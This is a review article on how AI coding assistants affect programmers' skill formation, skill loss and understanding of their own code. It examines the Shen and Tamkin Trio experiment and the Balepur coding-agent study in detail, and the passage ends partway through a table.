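# Skill formation and skill loss among programmers who use AI assistance

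## How programmers learn, and which skills checking code requires

AI coding tools use large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and code, to write, change and explain computer programs. Early versions finished the line a programmer was typing. Current tools can follow an instruction in plain English, edit many files and run the tests, which leaves the programmer to state the goal and check the result. Checking means reading the change, judging whether it does what it should, and finding the cause when it does not. Researchers in software engineering, education and psychology now study how working this way affects programmers.

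Programmers have mostly learned to judge code by writing it, getting it wrong and fixing it. If AI writes the code and people check it, it is unclear how newcomers will learn to check code and whether experienced programmers will keep that skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, which reports an experiment run with the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) write that people need to understand code and spot errors to supervise AI-written code, and that heavy use of AI may keep newcomers from learning to do either. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised a similar worry about industrial automation in 1983.

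### Three problems with similar names

Skill formation means gaining a new ability, such as learning to use an unfamiliar programming library (a package of ready-made code). A programmer who lets an AI handle the library may never learn it, and this can go unnoticed if the software works. Medical researchers call this failure to learn "never-skilling" or "upskilling inhibition". *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits the first term to Berzin and Topol, while Natali and colleagues (2025) prefer the second.

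Skill atrophy, or deskilling, means losing an ability through lack of practice. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, reviewed older research on skill decay and noted that mentally demanding skills fade faster with disuse than physical ones. They also pointed out that people can lose a skill while doing the job every day. For example, a surgeon who keeps operating well with an AI assistant has little reason to suspect that her own judgement has weakened. This argument was theoretical, and the researchers knew of no studies at the time that had measured how AI assistants affect their users' skills.

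Comprehension debt is a team's lack of understanding of a particular program. It builds up when a team produces code faster than anyone comes to understand it, and it makes the program harder to repair or extend later. An expert who inherits a stranger's code has this problem even though her skills are intact. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) credits the term to Jason Gorman and contrasts it with technical debt, the extra work that accumulates from shortcuts in the code itself. Developers can find technical debt by inspecting the code, but they don't notice comprehension debt until a task requires more understanding than they have.

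Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, describes a student team that ran into this problem in week eight of a course. Simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey met with them, no one could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system fitted together.

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, measured the same kind of gap on a much smaller scale. Their 35 participants, a mix of students, academics and professional developers, wrote one short piece of Java code themselves and produced another with an AI chat. The experimenter then planted errors in both, such as changing a plus to a minus or shifting a count by one, and asked the participants to find them. On average, they found 11% more errors in the code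 they had written themselves, and finished 20% faster. Comprehension dropped significantly among those who relied heavily on the chat and engaged little with the task. Each task involved only a single method, a small named block of code, so the study doesn't show how the gap grows in a system of ordinary size.

Writers use the term "cognitive debt" inconsistently. Many use it to mean comprehension debt, but as Oertel and colleagues document, others use it for weaker brain activity in people writing essays with ChatGPT, or for students' declining ability to work alone. Even within software engineering, Storey applies it to a team's shared understanding, while Oertel and colleagues apply it to one person's understanding relative to one task. The definition in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) covers both. It also measures the gap in understanding against what the work requires, which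 is useful because hardly anyone has ever understood, or needs to understand, the whole of a large system.

These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A competent programmer can reduce some comprehension debt by reading the code. Restoring a faded skill takes practice, and a person who never formed the skill has to learn it from the beginning. The problems also make one another worse, since someone who reads code poorly will presumably take longer to understand any given program.

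### Assisted and unaided performance

Assisted performance is how well a person does a task with AI available. Unaided performance is how well the same person does it without AI, and it shows what they have learned or kept. In 1991, *Partners in Cognition*, by Salomon, Perkins and Globerson, made this distinction for technology in general. It separated effects *with* a technology, which people achieve while working with it, from effects *of* the technology, which remain when they work alone.

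Psychologists make a related distinction between performance and learning. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines performance as what a teacher can observe during practice or just after it, and learning as the lasting change that lets someone remember and apply the material later. Either can occur without the other. In a 1930 experiment the paper describes, rats wandered a maze for ten days without any reward and made as many errors as rats that never got one. When food appeared on day 11, their errors fell at once to about the level of rats that had found food there from the start, which showed that they had already been learning the maze. Practice may also go smoothly but produce little learning, which is more relevant to AI assistance. Soderstrom and Bjork report that the conditions that produce the most errors during practice often produce the most learning.

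*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, Vassar et al., 2026) analysed results from 55 computer science students who were given three introductory programming tasks with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the code and the search group 69%. On a quiz straight afterwards, without access to the code, the ChatGPT group scored 41% and the search group 53%. Two days later the scores were 39% and 52%. Both groups' scores fell only slightly over the two days, so the difference probably arose during the tasks. The quiz covered both general programming concepts and details of the submitted solutions, so it partly measured memory of that code. Failing to remember the code is closer to comprehension debt than to a missing skill.

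Much research on AI in education does not separate how well students perform with AI from how well they perform without it. *The Wrong Test* (2026), a blog post about measuring learning, cites a count from a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) by Deng and colleagues. Of the 51 studies behind their estimate of ChatGPT's effect on performance, nine let students use ChatGPT during the test, nine clearly prohibited it, and 33 did not report whether they allowed it. In the 42 studies that did not clearly prohibit it, ChatGPT's help during the test may explain part of the higher scores.

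### What learning research predicts

*Learning by doing* is the idea that people acquire concepts by completing real tasks that require them. Shen and Tamkin connect it to two established teaching frameworks, Kolb's experiential learning cycle and problem-based learning, and they model AI help as a shortcut that lets people finish a task while skipping most of the learning. According to *Agents That Teach* (2026), developers with a problem used to search for answers, read explanations, weigh alternative solutions and then write a fix they could justify, but a coding agent can do all of that for them.

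The *generation effect* is the finding that people remember what they produce themselves better than what they read. In *The Generation Effect*, Slamecka and Graf (1978) gave some students cards such as "rapid-f", from which they had to produce the synonym "fast", while others read the finished pair "rapid-fast". Those who produced the words later recognized more of them. The advantage held across five experiments, but when students were tested on both words in each pair, it applied only to the word they had produced, not to the cue printed beside it. If that carries over to programming, a person who writes a prompt and reads the answer will remember the prompt better than the answer.

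*Retrieval practice* means recalling something from memory instead of rereading it. In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) had one group of students read a short passage about 14 times over four study periods. Another group read it for one period, then wrote down what they could remember three times, with no feedback. After five minutes, the rereaders recalled more, 83% against 71%. After a week they recalled less, 40% against 61%, although they had been more confident that they would remember. A programmer gets a little retrieval practice by trying to recall how a function works before looking it up. Asking the assistant each time is more like rereading, and may leave the programmer similarly overconfident about what they will remember.

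*Cognitive offloading* is handing mental work to a tool. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, define it as using physical action to reduce the mental demands of a task, as when someone sets a phone reminder. Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, asked people to copy arrangements of 12 pictures on a tablet that never showed the original and the copy at the same time. Half of them had to wait two seconds each time they looked back at the original. These people looked less often and copied less well, but they remembered more in a surprise test afterwards. In a later experiment, the researchers forced some participants to offload as much as possible and warned them about a memory test. The warning almost eliminated the harm to memory. This is encouraging for people who have to use AI at work and want to learn from it, because it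 suggests that intending to learn helps considerably.

Storey distinguishes offloading, which means deliberately delegating a limited task, from what Shaw and Nave call "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny.

All of this laboratory work used word pairs, short passages and pictures, mostly with university students. Applying it to someone who has spent a year directing an AI on a large program is a fairly large extrapolation.

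### The abilities that checking draws on

Shen and Tamkin took four abilities from a review of how computer science courses assess students: code reading, conceptual understanding, debugging and code writing. To see what each adds, suppose an AI changes an online shop's payment code so that it retries a failed charge up to three times.

A reviewer checking code that retries a bank payment after an error would use several skills. Code reading is working out what the code does, and researchers in program comprehension have several theories of how people do it. A reviewer who reads well notices that the retry happens after any error, including a timeout, when the bank simply has not answered. Conceptual understanding is a grasp of the principles behind the tools. A reviewer who has it knows something that isn't written in the code, which is that the money may already have moved when a timeout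 occurs, so a retry could charge the customer twice. Debugging is the ability to trace a problem to its cause and correct it. If the code goes live and customers complain, a programmer who debugs well can trace the complaints to the retry and fix it, while a weaker one might only refund each customer. Code writing includes knowing how to express the fix, or recognizing a good one, such as an identifier on each payment that lets the bank ignore repeats.

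Shen and Tamkin expect low-level details of writing code, such as the exact form of a command, to matter less as the tools improve. They left writing questions out of their test because programmers can easily correct mistakes in these details with an AI query or a web search. They seem right about what someone needs while reviewing code, but it is less clear that people can learn other skills, such as reading and debugging, without writing it. Someone who writes a program also rereads it, runs it, sees it fail and looks for the reason. If the learning research applies, programmers have gotten much of their practice in reading and debugging this way.

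### How much writing each kind of tool leaves

Autocomplete suggests the next few words or lines while a person types. The programmer still decides where to start and how to structure the program, and accepts or rejects each suggestion as it appears. A chat assistant answers questions and offers code, sometimes a complete solution, which the programmer must fit into the program. A coding agent plans the work and changes the program's files itself, so the person may write no code and only give instructions and review the results.

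How much a programmer types is an imperfect guide to how much she thinks. Writing a question for a chat assistant can force her to work out what she does not understand, and Shen and Tamkin watched participants reread the instructions and rewrite their questions before sending them. Autocomplete doesn't require this effort. Shen and Tamkin therefore suspect that agents and autocomplete both impair learning more than chat does, but their experiment tested only chat. Much of the research so far concerns chat assistants, and its findings may not apply to other kinds of tools.

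### Randomized experiments and effect sizes

Programmers who use AI may already differ from those who don't, so comparing the two groups is a poor way to measure AI's effects. For example, weak programmers or enthusiasts might use it more often. A randomized experiment assigns AI access by chance, which tends to even out differences in talent or experience, but only roughly in small groups. Shen and Tamkin had 26 people in each group, with nearly identical years of experience, yet six people in the group without AI had a perfect score on a preliminary quiz, compared with three in the group with AI.

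Some researchers, such as Oertel and colleagues, instead have each participant work under both conditions. Comparing each person with themselves makes small studies more sensitive, but the two conditions can interfere with each other. Hirshman and Bjork (1988) concluded that the generation effect was robust but that such designs had exaggerated its size.

An effect size puts results from different tests on a common scale. The usual one, Cohen's *d*, divides the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their group's average:

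*d* = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

If one group averages 70 points, the other 60, and the standard deviation is 20, then *d* = 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve (a normal distribution), about 69% of the higher group score above the lower group's average, compared with 50% if there were no effect. A difference of this size is worth caring about, but nearly a third of the higher group still score below the lower group's average. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Hedges' *g* is the same measure with a slight downward correction for small samples.

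Small studies call for caution because their striking results are often partly due to luck. In a pilot with 20 people, Shen and Tamkin found that AI use lowered quiz scores by *d* = 1.7, a very large effect. They planned the main experiment assuming an effect half that size, 0.85, and found one of 0.74.

Randomized experiments suit the study of skill formation because researchers can teach people something new and test them within an hour or two. Skill loss may take months or years, and it is hard to randomly assign programmers to work with or without AI for that long.

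## The Trio experiment: professional developers learning a new library

Programmers often have to learn a new library on the job, from a short tutorial and with a deadline. Shen and Tamkin recreated that situation in a session of about an hour. They gave 52 people who regularly write Python two small tasks in Trio, a library none of them had used, and let half of them work with an AI chat assistant. Then everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI. The people who had used AI scored clearly lower on the quiz and finished the tasks only slightly sooner.

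Trio is a Python library for asynchronous programming, which lets a program do other work while it waits for something, such as a reply from a website. Most Python programmers who need this use another library, asyncio. Trio has some concepts of its own, chiefly the "nursery", a block of code that starts several tasks and doesn't end until all of them have finished. Shen and Tamkin chose Trio because few people know it, using it takes more than fluency in Python, and its designers meant it to be easy to learn.

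In the first task, participants wrote a timer that printed a line every second while other functions ran. In the second, they wrote a function that fetched records and handled errors when some were missing. Both tasks came with instructions, starter code and a brief explanation of the Trio concepts involved.

Participants began with a short warm-up in ordinary Python, without AI. They then had up to 35 minutes for the Trio tasks, on a website that companies use for coding interviews. Both groups could search the web. The AI group also had a sidebar assistant, running OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could see their code and write a complete, correct solution to either task on request. The quiz had 14 questions, worth 27 points in total, on seven Trio concepts. Some questions were conceptual, such as what happens to a parent task when a child task raises an unhandled error. Others asked participants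 to work out when each task in a piece of code would start and finish, or to find a bug. Shen and Tamkin registered their marking scheme before running the experiment.

### What the pilots taught

Shen and Tamkin ran four pilots before the main experiment, and the first two failed because people in the control group used AI anyway. In the first pilot, which had 39 participants, 35% of the control group did so. In the second, which had 107, about 25% still used it despite stricter warnings, some of them for the quiz as well. Shen and Tamkin then moved to a different recruitment platform, where they could check compliance by watching screen recordings. This kind of cheating can hide a real effect, because control participants who secretly use AI have much the same experience as the AI group, and quiz answers written by AI don't measure what a participant learned. Other unsupervised online studies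 of AI and learning probably have this problem too.

Recordings from the third pilot showed participants scrolling between quiz questions because code in one gave away the answer to another, so the researchers split the quiz into separate pages. They also cut the number of tasks from five to two, since AI users were finishing more tasks and so encountering more Trio concepts. Using fewer tasks made the comparison cleaner, but it also removed one way AI might help people learn, which is letting them get further in the same time.

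In the fourth pilot, only 60% of the control group finished both tasks, compared with 90% of the AI group. The recordings showed control participants stuck on ordinary Python, such as how to format text or catch an error, so Shen and Tamkin added hints on these points for the main experiment. The AI group had been much faster in the pilot (*d* = 1.11), but most of that advantage disappeared in the main experiment. Some of it had presumably come from help with Python syntax, which the hints now gave everyone, though chance may also have played a part because the pilot had only 20 people.

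### The quiz scores

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. The p-value was 0.010, meaning that if AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance in about 1% of experiments. Shen and Tamkin describe the gap as 17%, or two letter grades.

These figures are slightly inconsistent. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15.4%, whereas a gap of 17 percentage points would be about 4.6 points. The 17% can't be a relative loss either, since a drop from 67% to 50% is a loss of about a quarter. The chart in Anthropic's summary shows the group without AI at about 65%, which fits the 15.4% better, so the real gap was probably about 15 percentage points. The discrepancy does not affect the main conclusion, and the reported effect size and p-value are consistent with each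 other.

The effect size was *d* = 0.738. Dividing 4.15 points by 0.738 gives a standard deviation of about 5.6 points, or 21% of the quiz. If scores follow a bell curve, about 77% of the people without AI scored above the AI group's average, and a randomly chosen person from the group without AI would outscore a randomly chosen AI user about 70% of the time. That is a large difference for 35 minutes of work, although many AI users still outscored people in the other group.

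With 52 participants, the size of the effect is very uncertain. The standard error of *d* for groups of size *n*₁ and *n*₂ is roughly

SE = √[ (*n*₁ + *n*₂) / (*n*₁*n*₂) + *d*² / (2(*n*₁ + *n*₂)) ]

For two groups of 26 this comes to 0.287. The 95% interval is *d* plus or minus 1.96 times that, or about 0.18 to 1.30. AI might have lowered quiz scores by as little as one point or as much as seven. The estimate of 0.738 may also be too high, because in an experiment this small, only an observed *d* above about 0.56 counts as statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.4, Shen and Tamkin could have found a significant result only by overestimating it, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

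Besides having more perfect scores on the preliminary quiz, the group without AI had slightly more experience with asynchronous programming. Twenty of its members had used asyncio, compared with 18 in the AI group. Shen and Tamkin did adjust for how long people took on the warm-up, and this barely changed the result (*d* = 0.725).

The gap was widest on the debugging questions and narrowest on code reading. Shen and Tamkin find this unsurprising, because both groups had read code during the tasks but the group without AI had run into more errors. They had not planned this comparison, and the quiz had only 14 questions across three types, so there were few of each. The comparison is worth repeating with a longer quiz, since supervisors need to be able to debug AI-written code when it fails.

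### Did AI save any time?

The AI group took about 23 minutes on average and the other group about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.391). These averages probably slightly understate how much AI helped, because four people without AI were still working on the second task when the 35 minutes ran out, while everyone with AI finished it.

Some AI users were slow because they spent so long using the assistant, up to 11 minutes in total, and others because they retyped its code. Nine people pasted the assistant's code, nine retyped it by hand, four did some of each, and four mostly wrote their own. Goedecke calculates in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that AI users were 25% faster if one leaves out those who mostly retyped. He is right that the experiment gives little reason to doubt that AI can speed programmers up, especially now that coding agents insert the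 code themselves. But his figure comes from dropping a slow group after seeing the results, so it is not a reliable estimate of the time saved.

People who retyped the assistant's code scored about the same as those who pasted it. This fits the generation effect, since retyping an answer is closer to reading it than to producing it.

### How junior were the participants?

Anthropic describes the participants as "mostly junior" software engineers, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Study*, a news report, at one point calls them "52 junior engineers". They were new to Trio, but the paper's data make it doubtful that most were junior. Of the 52, 29 had been coding for at least seven years, 19 for four to six years, and only four for one to three years. (Shen and Tamkin at first misprinted part of the table with these figures and corrected it a few days later, but the total of 29 is the same in both versions.)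 The figures count years of coding rather than employment, so someone who started at university could have seven years' experience and still hold a junior post. Most participants were between 25 and 35 and worked as professional or freelance developers.

The experiment therefore shows more about experienced programmers learning something new than about people learning to program. The group without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience. But *Opinionated Read*, a critical blog post, concludes from the same data that AI saved the least experienced developers a lot of time without making them learn less. That category contains four people, two in each group, which is far too few to support any claim about them.

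### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of 25 of the 26 AI users and sorted them into six patterns. The groups add up to 24 people, so one person seems not to have fit any pattern.

| Pattern | What people did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative AI debugging | Repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
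| Progressive AI reliance | Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| AI delegation | Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts, wrote the code and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Hybrid code-explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Generation then comprehension | Had the AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

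Averaged across the patterns, the twelve people in the three lower-scoring groups scored about 33%, and the twelve in the higher-scoring groups scored about 69%, roughly the same as people who worked without AI. These results don't establish that AI does no harm when people use it the right way, though InfoQ came close to that conclusion when it reported that how developers interacted with AI "determined outcomes more than whether they used it". Anthropic's summary is inconsistent about causation. It first says that how someone used AI influenced how much they retained, but later says that the analysis draws no causal link.

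The experiment can't show that the way participants used the assistant caused differences in their quiz scores, because the researchers randomly assigned access to it but participants chose how to use it. Someone who already understood asynchronous programming could ask one or two questions about Trio and write the code alone, while someone who was lost had more reason to ask for the whole solution. The first person would probably have scored higher on the quiz even if both had used AI in the same way. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) raises the same objection to several experiments of this kind. They randomize access to AI and find that outcomes vary with how people used it, but they can't rule out that stronger or more motivated learners chose the better ways of using it.

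The groups are also tiny. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 21 percentage points, the average of two people has a margin of error of about 29 points, and the average of four people about 20. The table's most striking number, the 86% for generation then comprehension, has the least evidence behind it.

Another reason for caution is how neatly the patterns divide people by score. If Shen and Tamkin had ignored behavior and split the AI users into top and bottom halves by quiz score, the average scores of the two halves would differ by about 1.6 standard deviations, or some 33 points, assuming bell-shaped scores. The gap between the two sets of patterns is 36 points. It would be surprising if behavior alone separated strong scorers from weak ones that well. Shen and Tamkin don't mention hiding the scores from whoever sorted the participants, and knowing the scores could have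 unintentionally influenced where that person placed borderline cases.

A proper test would assign people to the patterns at random, for example by giving some of them an assistant that explains but doesn't write code. Researchers have tried similar designs in other subjects. Until someone runs such a test with programmers learning a library, the six patterns are useful mainly as hypotheses.

### Learning from errors

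Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because its members ran into errors and had to resolve them. The median participant without AI encountered three errors, compared with one for the median AI user. Of the twelve people who completed both tasks without an error, ten had AI.

Many of the errors were mistyped names, which teach little, but others were more instructive. Calling an asynchronous function in Python produces a coroutine, an object whose code runs only when the program awaits it. A programmer who forgets `await` gets a warning that the coroutine was never awaited. One who passes Trio a coroutine instead of the function itself gets a different error. To fix either mistake, the programmer has to understand how functions and coroutines differ, which the quiz tested. People without AI made many more of these Trio-specific errors.

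The explanation is plausible and agrees with research finding that practice with more errors often produces more learning, but the experiment does not establish it. Working without AI led to more errors and higher scores, but that alone doesn't show that the errors caused the higher scores. People without AI also spent more time actively writing code and may have read the instructions more closely. One AI user said, "By using the AI assistant, I feel like I got lazy."

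*Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"* (2026), another critical blog post, objects that the iterative debugging group should have done well if this theory were right. The post says that this group encountered the most errors of any AI users, took the longest and scored the lowest. This is evidence against the idea that encountering errors is enough, but it is consistent with Shen and Tamkin's full explanation, which is that people learn by resolving errors on their own. The conceptual inquiry group also encountered many errors, but fixed them unaided and averaged 65%.

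Among AI users, those who devoted a larger share of their queries to debugging had lower scores (*r* = −0.41), while the total number of queries was not clearly related to scores. Again, the cause and effect could be reversed, because people who can't fix an error themselves may ask for help. The evidence is also thin, since the researchers counted only nine debugging queries in the whole AI group, compared with 79 requests for explanation and 51 for code. An experiment could test which explanation is right by letting everyone use AI to write the code, then making half of them fix any errors alone.

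### An immediate quiz and a short task

Participants took the quiz right after the tasks, and both blog posts doubt that it measured learning. *Opinionated Read* asks what the results would have been after four hours, a day or a week. Anthropic concedes that the study does not show whether immediate scores predict longer-term skill. The gap could have narrowed with time as everyone forgot, or it could have grown, since a delay can change such results a great deal, as it did in Roediger and Karpicke's experiment. The closest evidence from programming is Bergh and Vassar's ChatGPT experiment, in which the gap barely changed over two days.

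The quiz may also have rewarded memory more than understanding. Oertel and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own experiment, where people remembered more of the code they had written themselves and may have found errors in it for that reason. Shen and Tamkin's quiz was less prone to the problem because it asked how Trio works, not about the participant's own solution. Still, one control participant said they would have done much better if they could have looked back at their code, which they could have done at work.

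Thirty-five minutes is also very little time to learn a library. Shen and Tamkin say that skills ideally form over months or years, and their experiment can't show whether AI users would catch up the third or fourth time they used Trio. It does measure what programmers learn from a first encounter, which may be all they ever learn about a library they need only once.

### Working fast for a flat fee

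The researchers told participants to finish the tasks as fast as they could and paid them a flat $150. Nobody needed Trio afterwards. Several AI users wrote that they wished they had paid more attention to the library, and one said the time limit had changed how they normally work and left less time to understand the code. Programmers with more time, or with a reason to care about Trio, might use AI more thoughtfully and lose less. But according to Anthropic, participants knew that a quiz was coming. A similar warning protected people's memory in the picture-copying experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues. It did not prevent the loss here, perhaps because participants were also told to hurry. Many programmers also work under deadlines, so the time pressure is fairly realistic.

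*Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"* goes further and argues that the comparison is invalid. It says the control group worked under more stress and with worse tools, because the interview website apparently lacked the code completion that programmers are used to, and the AI made up for this. The post describes the study as a comparison of tools with no tools, which is an overstatement, since the control group had web search and the syntax hints. Extra stress should also have lowered the control group's scores, but they were higher than the AI group's. The lack of code completion is a stronger objection. If it made people in the control group think harder about every line, they may have learned more than programmers without AI normally would, which would exaggerate the gap.

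### An old model that people did not choose to use

GPT-4o was already an old model when the study appeared in January 2026, and Goedecke wonders whether a better one would have caused AI users fewer problems. A better model might have saved them time, but it seems less likely to have helped them learn. GPT-4o could already produce correct code for both tasks, and Shen and Tamkin attribute the AI users' weaker learning to their having too few problems. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), an experiment on building websites, examines coding agents, which Shen and Tamkin suspect do more harm than chat.

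There is also some evidence that the effect isn't limited to older models. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), by Liu and colleagues, 349 people solved fraction problems with GPT-5 available in a sidebar and 318 solved them without it, and then the researchers removed the assistant. Across all their trials (1,222 participants, according to Fan), AI improved performance while people had it and lowered it afterwards by *d* ≈ 0.42. Most adults have seen fractions before, so this is not quite the same as learning a new skill.

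The researchers encouraged the AI group to use AI and forbade it to everyone else. This makes the comparison fair, but it limits how well the average applies to work, where some programmers would use the assistant only when stuck and others would let it do everything. Only four of the AI users delegated all the work, and 21 of the 25 in the recordings asked for at least one explanation. The loss could be larger in a workplace where most people delegate. *Opinionated Read* adds that Shen and Tamkin didn't examine whether people with more experience of AI used it better.

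### Could people make up for it by doing more?

Goedecke accepts that people learn less from a task when AI does it, but replies that they may also do more tasks. If AI users learn 75% as much from each task, they can learn the same amount overall by completing a third more of them. The experiment could not test this because everyone had the same two tasks, but its results suggest that chat assistants don't save enough time to make up the difference. The four people who delegated everything took 19.5 minutes, compared with about 25 for those without AI, which would give them time for roughly 28% more tasks. Their quiz scores were about 60% of the control group's, so they would have needed about 67% more. This calculation is crude because the group was so small and because it assumes that extra tasks would teach at the same rate. Coding agents could change the result a great deal by making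 people several times faster, but a person who reads none of the code won't learn much, however many tasks they complete.

### Has anyone repeated it?

No one appears to have repeated the experiment with new participants. Doing so would be harder than it should be because Shen and Tamkin do not name the website they used, give the assistant's full instructions or publish the complete quiz, as *Opinionated Read* complains. They have released their annotated transcripts of the recordings, so others can at least check the six patterns.

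The closest thing to a replication in programming is Bergh and Vassar's experiment, which studied students doing general programming tasks rather than professionals learning a new library. It found an effect in the same direction, with an especially large difference in recall. Immediately after the session, 85% of those who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48% of those who had used ChatGPT.

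Results outside programming are mixed. According to Fan, in a 211-participant experiment by Contractor and Reyes (2026), access to an AI assistant raised unaided scores on supervised tests by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. Contractor and Reyes attribute this partly to students spending less time drafting text and more time reading and searching for information. In the Trio experiment, writing the code was the practice, and participants had been told to finish quickly. That difference may explain why the two experiments disagree, but no one has tested this.

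Other researchers already rely heavily on the Trio result. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), by Yao, finds that newer groups of competitive programmers practise differently from earlier ones, in a way consistent with AI use. Yao's data can't show that AI caused the change, so the paper cites Shen and Tamkin's experiment as its "complementary causal anchor". That experiment covered only an hour with an unfamiliar library, so it is weak evidence for claims about how people train over months or years.

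## The web game experiment: coding agents and understanding of one's own code

Unlike Shen and Tamkin, who tested a chat assistant, Balepur and colleagues (2026) studied a coding agent in *(Im)Paired Programming*. They had 54 computer science students build a small browser game. Half used an agent that edited their files, and half used a chatbot that gave short answers about syntax. The agent users got more of the game working but understood less of their own code. Both groups did about equally well when they then had to extend their games without the agent.

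The questions about understanding concerned one small program, so the experiment mainly measured comprehension debt and bears only indirectly on skill formation.

### An agent and a very limited chatbot

The game is a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Players take turns placing two symbols at a time, and five in a row wins, horizontally or vertically but not diagonally. Students also had to center the page and add a line of text showing whose turn it was or who had won. The work involved HTML for the page's content, CSS for its appearance and JavaScript for its behavior.

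Both AI systems ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The agent edited the student's files directly and then summarized its changes in at most two sentences. Students could accept the changes one file at a time or all at once, reject them, or overwrite them. If they sent another prompt without doing any of these, the system accepted the changes automatically.

Unlike the control group in the Trio experiment, the comparison group also had AI, but its chatbot gave much less help than most programmers are used to. The researchers instructed it to answer only questions about syntax, with at most three lines of generic example code, and to refuse to write game logic or debug code that students pasted in. Five students tried to get the chatbot to break these rules.

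The chatbot was so restricted that it was closer to a reference manual than to ChatGPT, and its users had to write most of the game themselves. The experiment is therefore close to a comparison between using an agent and programming by hand, so it probably overstates how much less people understand their code when they use an agent rather than an ordinary chat assistant.

### Questions about one's own code

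After the first task, students answered four kinds of questions that another AI model had tailored to each student's submitted code.

| Kind of question | Agent users | Chatbot users | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick out names that appear in one's code from invented ones | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
| Choose which of two equivalent pieces of code is one's own | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
| Say what a piece of one's code is for | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
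| Predict what a change to one's code would do | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

With the four kinds weighted equally, agent users averaged about 67% and chatbot users about 84%. The overall effect size was above 0.8, with a p-value below 0.002.

The largest difference was in recognizing one's own code. For example, a student might see one version that drew the board row by row and another that ran through all 25 squares in a single list, and have to say which was in their game. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Assuming students recognized some pieces and guessed at the rest, agent users recognized about 19% and chatbot users about 92%. This is largely a test of memory, and the generation effect would predict the result because the agent users hadn't written the code. The question may also have been easier for chatbot users because an AI wrote the false version, so a student's own style could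 have revealed the real one. However, the researchers compared a few questions from each group and noticed no difference in difficulty.

More surprisingly, agent users did as well as chatbot users on the questions in the last row of the table. One of these asked what would happen if the status line's label changed in the HTML file but not in the JavaScript that looks it up (the status would never update). Balepur and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been too easy, or that agent users still understood how the website behaved. The first explanation doesn't fit well, because chatbot users scored lower on these questions than on any other kind. It seems more likely that students could work out the answers from the code shown with the questions, without remembering it. If so, agent users could still read code but weren't familiar with their own. But the questions about purpose also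 showed the code, and agent users did much worse on those, so memory is probably not the whole explanation.

Agent users also had more code to understand. Their JavaScript files averaged 125 lines, compared with 83 for chatbot users, partly because they had met more of the requirements. To check whether unfinished games had produced easier questions, the researchers used a regression to estimate how each factor related to the scores with the others held constant. How well a student's game worked had little relation to comprehension, and the gap between the groups remained.

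They also used regressions to examine background knowledge, which they measured beforehand with 12 multiple-choice questions on web programming. Students who knew more understood their code better in both groups. Background knowledge also predicted how well the first game worked, but only among chatbot users. An agent user who knew little could submit a game about as good as one from someone who knew a lot. A working game was therefore a poor guide to what its author understood, which matters for teachers and managers who judge people by finished code.

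### Extending the game without the agent

For the second task, students had to color the symbols red and blue, let a player win by taking all four corners, and add a restart button. Only 16% said they had expected to extend or modify their code, so few had a reason to study it in advance. An AI model scored the results against a checklist. Agent users scored about 4 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from 16 points lower to 24 points higher. This is not a clear difference, but the experiment was too small to rule out a fairly large one in either direction.

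Balepur and colleagues think that two opposing effects produced this near-tie. They estimated each with a path model, which splits the difference between the groups into parts that pass through other measurements. In percentage points:

difference in extension score = part through first-task accuracy + part through comprehension + remainder

3.8 = 17.7 − 20.4 + 6.5

Agent users started with a game that worked better, which added about 18 points to their results, but they understood it less, which subtracted about 20. The remaining difference could easily be due to chance.

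This breakdown is less reliable than the simple comparison of the groups because it assumes that understanding the code caused students to extend it better. A diligent student would tend to understand the code and extend it well even if neither helped the other, and a 12-question quiz can't adjust for diligence. The two factors do seem to matter, though, since adding them to the regression raised the explained share of variation in extension scores from 5% to either 34% or 22% (the paper gives both figures).

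The paper's abstract concludes that agents "do not prepare users to extend their code", a stronger claim than the result supports. Agent users extended their games as well as the others did, and had better games to begin with. Someone who cared only about adding the next feature would have had little reason to avoid the agent. That could change in a large program, where a change in one place often breaks something elsewhere and good starting code may not make up for a lack of understanding. It could also change if the user had to find mistakes in the agent's work, which students didn't have to do in the second task.

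### Prompting and reviewing habits

The researchers then looked at whether agent users who worked in certain ways understood more of their own code. A student could appear in several rows of this table.

| What students did | Students | Average comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompting** | | |
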